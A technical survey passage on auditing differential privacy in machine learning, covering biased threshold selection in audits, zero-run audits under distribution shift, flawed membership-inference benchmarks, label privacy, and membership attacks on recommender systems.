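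**K-fold selection** splits the scores into K parts, usually five. The auditor chooses a threshold on one part, computes a bound on the other four, and repeats this for each part in turn. The auditor then reports the largest of the five bounds. Because the auditor picks the largest, each bound must hold at 99% confidence for the reported one to hold at 95%. Dorseuil and colleagues believe nobody had used the method in a privacy audit before.

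| Method | Bound in the example | Valid for one-run audits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed beforehand | 2.26 | Yes |
| Holdout, half of the models | 1.97 | Yes |
| Bonferroni, 20 thresholds | 1.93 | Yes |
| DKW | 1.09 | No |
| K-fold, five parts | 1.97 | Yes |

The table assumes that every method uses a threshold with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%. In practice, a preset threshold may perform much worse, and an auditor using DKW would choose a threshold with more false positives.

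In a one-run audit, the number of guesses takes the place of the threshold. The auditor can fix it, list a grid of values, or choose it using a random half of the canaries and count only the guesses on the other half. The last method is valid because the binomial limit holds even for an attacker who already knows some of the coins. The auditor can't use DKW, which needs independent scores, because all the scores come from the same model.

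One-run auditors can also let the number of guesses depend on the scores, an option that Dorseuil and colleagues do not test. Steinke and colleagues proved a version of their theorem that allows this, as long as the attacker hasn't seen the coins. For example, an attacker could guess on every canary whose score is clearly separated from the rest. With δ = 0, this flexibility requires no correction. With 5,000 canaries and δ = 10^−5, the auditor could correct for it by discounting 10 correct guesses and testing at 4% instead of 5%. The auditor still may not check the guesses against the coins and then decide how many to count.

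### The recomputed bounds

Dorseuil and colleagues reran an experiment from each of six papers and computed each bound in two ways from the same scores. In each table cell, the first number uses the paper's own method and the second uses the valid method with the highest average. All numbers are averages over 16 repetitions, at 99% confidence for Jagielski and colleagues and 95% for the others.

| Audit | Claimed ε = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Higher claims |
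|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, white-box | 0.54 → 0.04 | – | 3.11 → 1.84 | 6.83 → 5.38 | 16: 14.08 → 11.95 |
| Steinke and colleagues, one run | 0.55 → 0.36 | 1.13 → 0.85 | 2.04 → 1.67 | 3.57 → 3.09 | – |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, one run | 0.70 → 0.47 | 1.44 → 1.06 | 2.69 → 2.13 | 5.18 → 4.39 | – |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, last layer only | 0.63 → 0.16 | 1.52 → 1.01 | 3.47 → 2.74 | – | 10: 9.14 → 8.06 |
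| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, final model | 0.72 → 0.49 | – | 3.31 → 3.01 | 7.11 → 6.60 | 12: 10.57 → 9.86; 24: 20.02 → 18.94 |
| Jagielski and colleagues, final model | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 1.10 | – |

In the first five audits, the bounds fell by between 5% and 93%. The relative drop was largest at small ε, where the signal is weak and sampling error makes up more of the result. At a claimed ε of 1, the bound by Nasr and colleagues fell nearly to zero. The correction also weakens their evidence that the theoretical analysis of DP-SGD is tight. At claimed ε of 4 and above, their original method gave bounds of 78% to 88% of the claimed value, while the valid methods gave 46% to 75%.

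The correction did not change the ranking of the two one-run methods at any claimed ε. The last-layer audit by Annamalai and De Cristofaro still gives a lower bound fairly close to the claimed value at ε = 10.

Jagielski and colleagues used a valid method, holding out half of their models. They picked the threshold with the highest observed ratio of TPR to FPR, which favours thresholds with very few false positives and therefore wide confidence limits. K-fold selection raised their bounds by 16% to 40%, partly because it used more of the models and partly because it chose the threshold differently. At a claimed ε of 2, choosing the threshold with the highest confidence bound raised the result from 0.37 to 0.46 with the same holdout set, and K-fold selection raised it to 0.52.

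No method was best in every experiment. DKW and K-fold gave the highest bounds in the multi-run audits, and holdout and K-fold in the one-run audits. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend K-fold as a default because it always came first or second. Their table of best results slightly overstates the bounds an auditor would get by committing to one method. For example, in the Nasr and colleagues audit at a claimed ε of 4, DKW gave the 1.84 in the table and K-fold gave 1.43.

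### How much of the drop is bias

The bounds drop partly because the valid methods remove the bias and partly because these methods are conservative. In the simulation, none of them produced bounds above the true value in more than 0.42% of audits, although the nominal error rate was 5%.

Even a preset threshold gives a cautious bound. For the Gaussian route to overestimate μ, the combined sampling error in the two error rates must exceed the sum of their safety margins, each about 1.96 standard errors. If the two standard errors are equal, the combined error has a standard deviation only √2 times as large as either one, so it must exceed 2 × 1.96/√2 ≈ 2.77 standard deviations. That happens about 0.28% of the time, close to the rates in the simulation. The remedies make the bound even more cautious. Part of the drop therefore comes from using stricter methods than necessary, and a better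 method could recover some of it.

Dorseuil and colleagues could not separate the two effects in the real audits because they don't know the true ε there. They conclude that the uncorrected numbers are still informative estimates of leakage but should not be used as certified lower bounds. This seems fair. A program with a claimed ε of 8 may well leak at least 3.57, but the audit does not establish this at 95% confidence.

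In a tight audit, the way the threshold is chosen can decide whether a correct program seems to break its guarantee. In the last-layer audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro, the highest bound from five repetitions was 1.37 for a claimed value of 1, 2.10 for 2 and 4.28 for 4. At face value, these bounds refute all three guarantees. Annamalai and De Cristofaro attributed the excess to random variation, noting standard deviations of about 0.4, and reported the averages as their main results. Each of the high values was selected twice, first for the best threshold and then for the best repetition. Even if every repetition had given a valid 95% bound, the highest of the five could have been wrong up to 23% of the time.

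### The best canary and the best attack

The same error occurs when an auditor tries several canaries or attacks and reports the best result. In their black-box audits, Steinke and colleagues reported whichever attack gave the highest bound. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Lu, Munoz and colleagues, 2022) defines the aim of an audit as a search for the datasets and the set of outcomes that give the highest lower bound. The search is legitimate because ε limits every attack on every pair of neighbouring datasets. If the error rates were known exactly, the highest value would be the right one to report, but when they are estimated, the auditor has to account for the search.

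If an auditor computes a bound for each of three canaries at 95% confidence and reports the highest, the chance of an overestimate can be as high as 15%. Computing each bound at 98.3% confidence brings the total risk back to 5%. In the example with 200 true positives and 10 false positives, this lowers the bound from 2.26 to 2.12. If the auditor also searches over 20 thresholds for each canary, the correction has to cover all 60 combinations. With dozens of canaries, it may take less computation to choose the best one using a small set of trial models, then train new models for the bound.

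Testing the same algorithm at many values of δ creates further opportunities for error. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that if an auditor ran an independent test for every (ε, δ) pair on a trade-off curve, they would eventually reject any guarantee, even a true one. In one comparison, they therefore ran the attack once and fixed the number of guesses at the best choice for δ = 10^−5.

Choosing among the five remedies can introduce the same bias. An auditor who computes bounds by holdout, DKW and K-fold, then reports the highest, is again using the results to make the selection. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore advise choosing the method before looking at the scores.

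## Auditing when membership was not assigned at random

All the audits described so far depend on the auditor choosing at random, before training, which records to include. A regulator, a journalist or a data owner usually comes in after training. They can query the finished model, and they may know some records that were in its training data and some that were not, but they did not choose which. Cebere and colleagues call an audit of this kind a zero-run audit. They compare it to an observational study in medicine, where the researcher did not decide who took the drug and must allow for differences between the people who did and the people who didn't.

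An audit can report leakage even from a program that ignores its training data and always outputs the same model. Such a program has a true ε of zero. If the known members are books published before 2020 and the known non-members are books published after 2023, an attacker can ignore the model and sort the books by vocabulary and topic. If the attacker sorts 950 of 1,000 books correctly, the binomial limit for one-run audits gives a lower bound on ε of about 2.7. The limit is sound, but its proof requires that each record's membership be decided by a fair coin flip, independent of the record's content. This audit doesn't meet that requirement, because membership depends on publication date, which an attacker can often infer from a book's content.

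An attacker can do this unintentionally. A language model usually predicts text from the period of its training data better than later text, even if it never trained on the earlier text. An ordinary attack based on the model's loss can therefore classify a book as a member because of its age.

### Benchmarks that an attacker can solve without the model

Many researchers who tested membership attacks on large language models did not know the full training set, so they collected likely members and later looked for similar texts that could not have been in it. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight benchmarks built this way. For each, they built a "blind" attack that never queries a model, and it beat the best published result from attacks that do.

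| Benchmark | Measure | Best attack using a model | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI image captions | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

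WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events in 2023 or later. A blind attack that finds the latest date in each passage reaches a TPR of 52.3%, and a classifier that counts words reaches 94.7%. By the direct formula, the classifier's TPR and FPR would suggest an ε of about 2.9 for any model. For the arXiv papers, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives.

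Careful matching of members and non-members helped less than hoped. For LAION-MI, foreign captions were translated into English, and a subset was kept in which members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. Some individual captions could still be identified by characters that were much more common among members. Comparing papers from adjacent months removed most of the shift between members and non-members, but attacks that used a model then also found almost no sign of membership.

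These results show that the benchmarks cannot distinguish an attack that detects membership from one that detects dates. The published attacks may have detected membership as well as the shift, but cleaner comparisons suggest that the membership signal is weak. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), Duan and colleagues tested attacks on Pythia, a family of open language models, using the training and test portions of the Pile, the public text collection that Pythia was trained on. The attacks did barely better than chance on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counted how often each text occurred in published training data and found no change in the loss signal beyond noise between 1 and 1,000 copies.

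*CheckMIABench* (2026) obtains matching groups of members and non-members from models with a known, shuffled training order. The auditor takes a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Texts the model had already processed by then are members, and texts that come later in the training order are non-members. Because the developer shuffled the order, both groups come from the same distribution. An outsider can do this only if the developer has published the checkpoints and the training order.

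### Why a low score does not prove training use

A data owner who wants to prove in court that a model was trained on their work faces a related difficulty. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the proof requires a bound on the FPR, the chance of accusing a developer who did not use the work. That chance is defined over training runs that leave the work out. An outsider cannot do these runs because the rest of the training data and the procedure are usually secret, and the runs would be extremely expensive.

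A test's false positive rate on other known non-members can differ from its rate on the text in question. Suppose that half of the models trained without a certain article still have a loss of 0 on it, because of randomness in training, and the other half have a loss of 1. On every other unused article, the loss is always 1. A test that accuses the developer of training on an article when the loss is below 0.5 has a false positive rate of 50% for this article, but the article's owner would estimate 0% from the others.

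Unpublished drafts have the same author and subject as the published text, but they are not ideal non-members, because publication leads other web pages to repeat details from the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text with the other name.

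They show that a ranking test avoids these problems if, before publication, the owner draws a string at random from N candidates and hides it in the work, for example in a web page's code. After training, the owner ranks all N candidates by the model's loss. If the model is independent of the draw, the chance that the hidden string ranks in the top k is at most k/N, however the model behaves. They argue that watermarks and long verbatim extracts can also serve as evidence.

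In a privacy audit, the auditor already knows which records are members and doesn't have to prove it. But the auditor still needs to know how the model would have scored those records if it had not trained on them, and that comparison is missing here too.

For a few open models, auditors can compare the results of training with and without particular documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, replacing selected passages with documents from 7,814 matched pairs. The published model, trained from the same seed on otherwise identical data, served as the reference without those documents. Because the reference was so close, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used. However, documents varied so much that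 inferences about a single one remained unreliable.

### Correcting for what the records reveal

Cebere and colleagues try to measure how much the records alone reveal about membership and to remove that part from the audit. They use the propensity score π(x), the probability that an audit record x is a member, given only the record itself. When fair coin flips decide membership, every propensity score is 0.5, whereas in the book example the scores are all close to 0 or 1.

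Bayes' rule splits the attacker's evidence about a record into two parts that add up:

log-odds of membership = ln(π(x) / (1 − π(x))) + evidence from the model.

For an algorithm with a guarantee of ε and δ = 0, the second part lies between −ε and ε. The size of the first part, written ε_DS(x), is the leak from the distribution shift.

The global correction subtracts the largest such leak from the whole audit. If every propensity score lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the deduction is ln 4, or 1.39, and an uncorrected bound of 2.7 falls to about 1.3. The auditor may set aside a small share of records outside that range by allowing a larger δ. The deduction stays the same even if nearly all the scores are close to 0.5, so a few records with extreme scores can reduce the bound to zero.

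The pointwise correction adjusts each guess separately. For a record with a propensity score of 0.8, an attacker facing an algorithm with ε = 1 can be right at most 91.6% of the time, compared with 73.1% if a fair coin had decided membership. The auditor therefore counts each correct guess on such a record as an error with a probability of about 20%. This brings the maximum success rate back to 73.1%, so the usual one-run limit applies again. The auditor leaves guesses on records with a score of 0.5 unchanged.

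The version for trade-off curves, which Cebere and colleagues used in their experiments, is stricter. It keeps a correct guess with probability 25% if the propensity score is 0.8, and only about 1% if it is 0.99. This shrinks the effective sample, so the attacker does best to guess on records whose content reveals little about membership.

### Estimating the propensity scores

The auditor doesn't know the true propensity scores, so he or she has to estimate them by training a classifier to tell members from non-members, using a separate set of records and no output from the audited model. If the classifier used the model's losses, its scores would reflect real leakage as well as distribution shift, and the correction would remove both.

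The corrected bound holds for any number of records if the propensity scores are exact or exaggerate the distribution shift. If the propensity classifier underestimates the shift, the bound may be too high, and the audit can mistake the shift for leakage. This makes a zero-run audit riskier than the audits in earlier sections, where a weak attack lowered the bound but left it valid.

Cebere and colleagues use the bootstrap to account for sampling error. They resample the classifier's training records with replacement, retrain the classifier and recompute the privacy bound. After 600 repetitions, they report the 2.5th percentile of the bounds and allow another 2.5% chance of error for the audit itself. The resulting 95% confidence is guaranteed only as the number of records goes to infinity, and only under smoothness conditions that nobody can check in practice.

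The bootstrap also cannot reveal a difference that the classifier cannot detect. If the classifier's input is a summary of each text that omits dates, all 600 versions will miss any difference in dates. Cebere and colleagues therefore recommend trying several classifiers and publishing the propensity scores, so that a sceptic can look for a stronger classifier. Finding one would refute the audit, but a failed search doesn't prove that the audit is valid.

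### What the corrected audits found

The first test used simulated data with a true μ of 2/3. As the records became more revealing, the uncorrected bound rose above the true value, while both corrected bounds stayed below it. The global correction soon stopped giving a useful bound, but the pointwise correction still gave one under moderate shift.

They then audited GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, while fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 collection. The members were passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training set. A second copy of GPT-2 generated the non-members. The ranges in the table cover six propensity classifiers.

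| Passes through the data | μ without correction | μ with pointwise correction |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.725 | 0.172–0.211 |
| 75 | 1.399 | 0.498–0.577 |
| 150 | 1.856 | 0.670–0.758 |

At the last checkpoint, the correction removed about 60% of the bound. Some of that reduction occurs because the correction is conservative, so the difference between the columns does not measure the distribution shift exactly. The upward trend is more convincing than any single value because every checkpoint was tested on the same passages, so the shift between them stayed the same. The model's predictions on unseen text were also getting worse, which is a common sign of memorization.

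The correction worked here because the two kinds of passage were fairly similar. The propensity classifiers had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, and 60% to 70% of the effective sample remained. The emails compared in an earlier study of Pythia were much less alike. One group was Enron emails, which are in the Pile, and the other came from a spam-filtering collection called TREC. Classifiers could separate the two with an AUC of about 0.98, and the corrected privacy bound was 0. The groups overlap too little to show whether Pythia protects the Enron emails, so the bound of 0 is not evidence that it does. Cebere and colleagues prove that no method can audit a model from groups that do not overlap at all.

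Even an official test set can differ from the training data. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, classifiers told the training and test sets apart with an AUC of up to 0.847, although the two supposedly match. The correction left only 14% of the effective sample. The collection also contains near-identical frames from the same sequence. If one frame is a member and the next is not, the model may behave as if it had trained on both, and the audit will then miss real memorization. Propensity scores do not correct for this, because the two groups of photographs can have the same distribution while individual photographs remain closely related.

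### Generated non-members

An auditor who has no suitable non-members can try to make some. In PANORAMIA, which Kazmi and colleagues introduced in 2024, the auditor trains a generative model on known members and uses its output as non-members. The method must assume that generated records are close enough to real ones that no record reveals its origin beyond a fixed limit. Cebere and colleagues show that this is a special case of their global correction, in which even unusual records must stay within that limit.

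The assumption failed in an attempt to reproduce PANORAMIA's experiment on CIFAR-10. The generated images looked realistic, but every classifier tested could distinguish them from real ones, with AUCs of roughly 0.915 to 0.975. The two sets overlapped too little for a meaningful bound. The reproduction needed a different generator, based on a diffusion model, whose images were selected to match the variety and difficulty of the real ones. With those images, the corrected μ was between 0.576 and 0.622 for a network trained from scratch, and at most 0.083 for a pre-trained network with only its last layer fine-tuned.

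Generated records may not be adequate even if each one is realistic. Real emails quote each other, share signatures and belong to long threads. A generator that writes each email separately loses these links. Their absence may help an attacker spot the fakes and may also change how the audited model scores them.

### Predicting the missing scores

In *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) leave the records unchanged and estimate the losses that fresh records of the same kind as the members would have had. They train a regression model on the available non-members to predict the audited model's loss from a record's content, then apply it to the content of the members.

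This requires two records with the same measured content to have the same distribution of losses, whichever group they come from. It also requires non-members that resemble the members, because otherwise the regression has to extrapolate. Yang and colleagues use the non-members to estimate the extrapolation error. They train the regression on the non-members least like the members, predict the losses of the non-members most like the members, and compare the predictions with the true losses. They then extend the error to the larger distance between non-members and members and subtract it from the bound.

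One test audited a CIFAR-10 classifier using strongly brightened photographs as non-members. This gave a μ of 1.51 without correction and 0.42 with it, compared with 0.76 when the non-members were ordinary unseen photographs. For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on arXiv papers from February 2023, with papers from February 2026 as non-members, the corrected values were 1.37 and 1.39, compared with 1.49 with matching papers. As the shift grew in these comparisons, the two corrections by Cebere and colleagues often gave values close to zero.

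The higher bounds are less well supported. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee under assumptions an auditor could realistically verify. Their theorem relates the corrected bound to the one matching non-members would have given, but it assumes that the real extrapolation is no worse than the practice ones. They also compute two versions of the bound and report the larger, the kind of selection that inflated bounds in earlier audits.

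### Random strings that were already in the data

Some records became members by chance, even though the auditor did not randomize them. Code repositories and discussion forums contain many cryptographic hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, observe that any other string of the same format was equally likely to end up in the text. An auditor can therefore generate as many alternatives as needed after training and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the real string.

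As in the version by Mahloujifar and colleagues with more than two possible answers, the attacker chooses from a list, here one real identifier and c − 1 generated ones. For an algorithm with a guarantee of ε and δ = 0, where neighbouring datasets swap one string for another, the choice is right with probability at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε).

The number of correct picks then gives a lower bound on ε, as in a one-run audit. Longer lists increase the largest lower bound the audit can certify. With 197 identifiers and no mistakes, that maximum is about 4.2 at 95% confidence for lists of two and 7.6 for lists of 32.

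Rossi and colleagues tested the audit by fine-tuning Pythia models with DP-SGD on 197 identifiers from the Pile's test set. Longer lists of candidate strings gave higher bounds when the claimed ε was large, but shorter lists worked better when it was small, because the attacker could rarely find the right string among 32. The identifiers made up the entire fine-tuning set, and the models saw each one 20 times. A model would memorize a hash much less strongly if it appeared in a full pretraining collection. The reported bounds are also somewhat too high because they come from the better of two attacks.

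The same strings can show that a model trained on a given collection. Rossi and colleagues ran tests with 100 identifiers each. The p-values were at most 0.0031 for every collection the models had trained on, and at least 0.066 for the collections they had not trained on.

The generated strings must match the format of the real ones exactly. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated strings that did not match, they got false positives. A mismatch in upper and lower case alone can cause them. The bound on ε also assumes that each string occurs in only one record. A popular wallet address may appear on hundreds of pages, and the audit then measures the combined influence of all of them. The audit also measures how well a model memorizes random strings, which may differ from how well it memorizes a person's messages.

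### Private labels

In advertising data, the sensitive part of a record is often only its label, such as whether a user clicked on an ad. Label privacy is a form of DP that protects the label and treats everything else as public. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, audits this guarantee by tossing the coins after training. For each training record, the coin decides whether the auditor shows the attacker the real label or a substitute drawn from the predictions of another model, called the proxy. The attacker has to say whether the label is real or a substitute.

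The auditor can use every training record as a canary because the coin is fair and the training data stay unchanged. A company that retrains its models regularly can use an earlier version as the proxy with almost no extra work. Generating a plausible label is also much easier than generating a whole plausible record.

The audit assumes that nobody could distinguish real labels from substitutes without the audited model. If the two distributions differ by up to τ in total variation distance, the largest gap in the probability of any event, the auditor in effect must add τ to the FPR. For an attack with a TPR of 20% at an FPR of 1%, a τ of 0.05 reduces the estimate of ε from ln 20, or 3.0, to ln(20/6), or 1.2. Estimating τ is hard, and Kalemaj and colleagues recommend setting it to zero if the proxy is the best model available.

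This is a strong assumption for photographs. If the proxy mistakes a cat for a dog, anyone who looks at the picture can spot the substitute label. An audited model that recognizes animals better than the proxy would also help the attacker, even if it had memorized no labels. Running the same game on labelled records that neither model trained on would measure this effect.

On CIFAR-10, the average bounds for four training methods were between 0.43 and 0.90 at a claimed ε of 1, and between 1.86 and 2.22 at a claimed ε of 10. On Criteo, an advertising-click dataset, they were between 0.34 and 0.61 at a claimed ε of 1, and at most 1.48 at a claimed ε of 8. These figures use the best of 100 choices for the number of guesses, although Kalemaj and colleagues report similar results with a fixed number. In a test on synthetic data, where the true ε was known, the audit overestimated small values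 of ε when the attacker made few guesses.

### Tests that rely on exchangeability

A last group of methods gives up on measuring ε and asks only whether a model trained on certain documents. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published such a method in November 2026. They give each document a score based on the model's predictions and compare it with the scores of n documents that are known non-members. The p-value is

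p = (1 + number of non-members with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1).

If a document outscores all 99 comparison documents, p is 0.01. This p-value relies on exchangeability, which means that if the document was not in the training data, its score was equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If exchangeability holds only approximately, the false positive rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of the scores and an exchangeable one. An auditor cannot directly measure that distance. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which uses a similar test for memorized passages, calls exchangeability a best effort in practice.

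A small p-value is evidence that a collection was used in training, but it does not measure how much the model leaks, because a large enough collection can produce a small p-value even when ε is tiny. Niu and colleagues tested a Pythia model on collections of arXiv papers in which half the papers were members. Their collection-level test flagged about 75% of the collections with 30 papers and all of those with 100, but their procedure for identifying individual papers found fewer than 10% of the members.

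The choice of comparison documents can invalidate the guarantee. Niu and colleagues increased the share of long answers among the non-members in a collection of medical questions and answers. When members made up a tenth of the collection, the share of false accusations rose above the 10% limit the procedure was supposed to enforce.

Their test on books has a more basic problem, because success may again reflect when the books were written. The test uses the BookTection benchmark, with 105 classic books from 2021 or earlier as members and 60 books from 2023 as non-members. Das and colleagues had left BookTection, an extension of BookMIA, out of their study because they expected it to have the same flaw.

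## When only ranked recommendations are visible

Recommender systems suggest films, songs or products by learning from the past choices of many users. The model scores every item for each user, but users and auditors outside the company usually see only a top-K list, which shows the K highest-ranked items without their scores.

The conversion from error rates to ε still holds. Computing a list from a private model is post-processing, so an auditor who trains models with and without a canary and reads only the lists can use the same formulas and confidence limits. The resulting bound may be much smaller than one based on scores.

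This argument requires the model to be the only input to the list that can depend on whether the canary was in the training data. The best-known attacks on recommenders do not meet this condition, so their success rates can't be converted into a bound on what training leaks.

### The loss at the cut-off

Suppose the canary is a user who gave an obscure item a high rating, and the auditor requests a list for a different account. Across training runs, the item's score for that account is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 if the canary was absent and 2 if it was present. If the auditor could see the scores, the trade-off curve would be Gaussian with μ = 2, which corresponds to an ε of about 10.0 at δ = 10^−5.

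In a ranked list, the auditor sees the item only if its score is above the cut-off, which depends on the scores of the competing items. If the item appears, the auditor guesses that the canary was present. The table shows the result for two cut-offs, first with exact error rates and then with the expected counts from 1,000 models per side at 95% confidence.

| Cut-off | FPR | TPR | Direct bound on ε, exact rates | Direct bound on ε, 1,000 models | μ, exact rates | Bound on μ, 1,000 models |
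|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 1.67 | 1.50 | 2 | 1.81 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 13.8% | 4.9 | 3.05 | 2 | 1.35 |

The algorithm and its leak are the same in both rows, but the direct formula gives a bound almost three times as high at the stricter cut-off. The Gaussian formula gives μ = 2 in both cases, since 1 − (−1) and 3.09 − 1.09 are both 2. An auditor who can justify the Gaussian assumption therefore loses only some precision, but without it the bound depends on where the cut-off falls. An auditor who could see scores could choose a strict threshold, but when only the ranked list is visible, the company sets the cut-off by choosing the list's length.

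Neither method works with a very strict cut-off. At a cut-off of 6, the item would appear in only about 3 of 100,000 lists even with the canary present, so an audit of ordinary size would find nothing.

The cut-off also varies between training runs, because the competing items' scores change. If it varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the list shows only whether the item's noisy score is above a noisy cut-off. This lowers μ to 2/√2, or 1.41, and ε to about 6.6. No formula can undo this loss, but the auditor can recover some information from the item's position in the list, or by requesting lists for several accounts with different tastes, since the item will be closer to the cut-off for some of them.

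### How attacks turn a list into a score

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, showed how to attack a recommender when its lists are the only visible output. The attacker knows which items the target user has rated or bought and sees the user's recommendations. From a separate collection of ratings, the attacker computes a short vector for each item, so that items with similar audiences have similar vectors. The attacker then averages the vectors of the items in the user's history and subtracts the average for the recommended items. A small difference suggests that the recommendations are tailored to the user's taste. To learn which differences indicate a member, the attacker trains a shadow recommender with known members and fits a small neural network to the results.

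The attack on neural collaborative filtering, a common type of recommender, reached an AUC of 0.987 on Amazon music ratings when the shadow recommender was the same type. The AUC fell to 0.554 when the shadow recommender was a different type. Giving more weight to items near the top of the list improved the attack, so the order of the items carries information. In one attack on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, shortening the lists from 100 items to 20 lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.764.

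*Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs no shadow recommender. The attacker opens an account with no history and records the popular items the system recommends to it. If the target user's recommendations are closer to the user's own history than to these popular items, the attacker guesses that the user was a member. The TPR was 96.0% at an FPR of 2.5% against neural collaborative filtering, and 99.9% at an FPR of 3.3% against GRU4Rec, which also uses the order of a user's choices.

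*Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a survey by He, Chen and colleagues (2025, updated 2026), describes several later attacks. Zhu and colleagues query the system many times, train a copy to reproduce its lists, and then attack the copy, whose scores they can see. This is legitimate in an audit because making a copy only from the lists is also post-processing. Zhong and colleagues test whether a particular rating or purchase was in the training data by comparing that item with each item in the list, giving more weight to the higher-ranked ones. Whether the user ever bought the item is a separate question, because a good recommender can predict purchases that were not in its training data. He, Chen and colleagues also warn that lists of ten items or fewer often provide only a weak signal.

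### Different rules for members and non-members

A TPR of 96.0% at an FPR of 2.5% would suggest an ε of about 3.65 under the direct formula. But in these experiments, members receive personalized lists while non-members receive the most popular items, so an attacker can succeed by recognizing which rule the system used, even if the trained weights reveal nothing.

Zhang and colleagues' proposed defence tests this. It leaves the trained recommender and the members' lists unchanged, but gives each non-member a random tenth of a larger pool of popular items. The attack's AUC against neural collaborative filtering on Amazon music fell from 0.987 to 0.576. Against a latent factor model, it was between 0.500 and 0.513 on all three datasets. Changing non-members' lists can't change what the weights reveal about members, so the attack had largely detected the serving rule. Against the simplest recommender,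 the AUC on Amazon music was still 0.812, but that may also reflect the serving rule, because the non-members' lists still weren't personalized.

A shop could take its item similarities from a public catalogue and never train on its customers. If it personalized lists only for customers in its database, these attacks would identify those customers almost perfectly. This would be a real disclosure to anyone who can see a customer's list, but it would not be evidence against a privacy guarantee for the model. The shop uses the customer's stored history to make the list, so the list is not post-processing of the model.

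Even with a single serving rule, a close match between a person's recommendations and their history doesn't prove membership, because the system may have learned the same taste from someone else's data. *Fast Differentially Private Matrix Factorization*, a 2015 paper, gives the example of spouses who are likely to receive similar recommendations because they share much of the same location history. A list that fits the husband's history may come entirely from his wife's data.

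Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems*, agree that the earlier attacks worked mainly because members and non-members got different algorithms. They study hybrid recommenders, which use one algorithm for everybody and can personalize a list from attributes such as age when there is no history. The attacker obtains the user's normal list and a reference list based on the attributes alone, and computes

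ρ = distance(list, history) / distance(list, reference list).

If ρ is below 1, the attacker guesses that the user was a member.

This avoids the contrast with popular items, but a system that reads a user's history when it makes the list will tend to recommend similar items whether or not it trained on that user. A ratio below 1 may then show only that the system read the history.

Chi and colleagues also argue that the ratio separates members from non-members better than a plain distance because it is non-linear. They assume that the two distances add up to a constant. If x is the distance to the history as a share of that constant, the ratio equals x/(1 − x). This rises with x, so it ranks users in the same order as x and gives the same trade-off curve. Any advantage must come from differences between users' reference lists.

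### Joint differential privacy

Personalization also makes it hard to give a useful privacy guarantee. If standard DP covered every list, a user's own recommendations could hardly depend on that user's ratings. Jain, Thakkar and Thakurta (2017) point out in *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited* that such recommendations would be trivial and inaccurate. Designers of private recommenders therefore often use joint differential privacy, which limits a user's influence on what all other users receive, but not on the user's own recommendations.

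Write D for the full dataset, D_−i for the dataset without user i, and A_−i for the outputs that everyone except user i receives. In the version used by Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Private Alternating Least Squares*, an algorithm satisfies joint differential privacy if, for every user i and every set S of outputs,

Pr[A_−i(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A_−i(D_−i) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D_−i exchanged. Chien and colleagues find the idea already implicit in work by McSherry and Mironov from 2009 and credit Kearns and colleagues with the formal definition in 2014. Jain and colleagues compare two possible sets of data from user i instead of presence and absence. That is the swap convention, so the values of ε in the two papers are not directly comparable. They note that the guarantee holds even if all the other users collude against user i, as long as user i keeps their own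 recommendations private.

Matrix factorization can be made private in this way. It assigns a vector to each user and each item, and predicts a rating by taking the dot product of the two. Alternating least squares computes the user vectors from the item vectors, then the item vectors from the user vectors, and repeats. The private version limits the length of every user vector and the size of every rating, and uses at most k ratings per user to compute the item vectors. It then adds Gaussian noise to the sums used to compute each item vector. The user vectors need no noise, because each depends only on that user's ratings and on item vectors that are already private.

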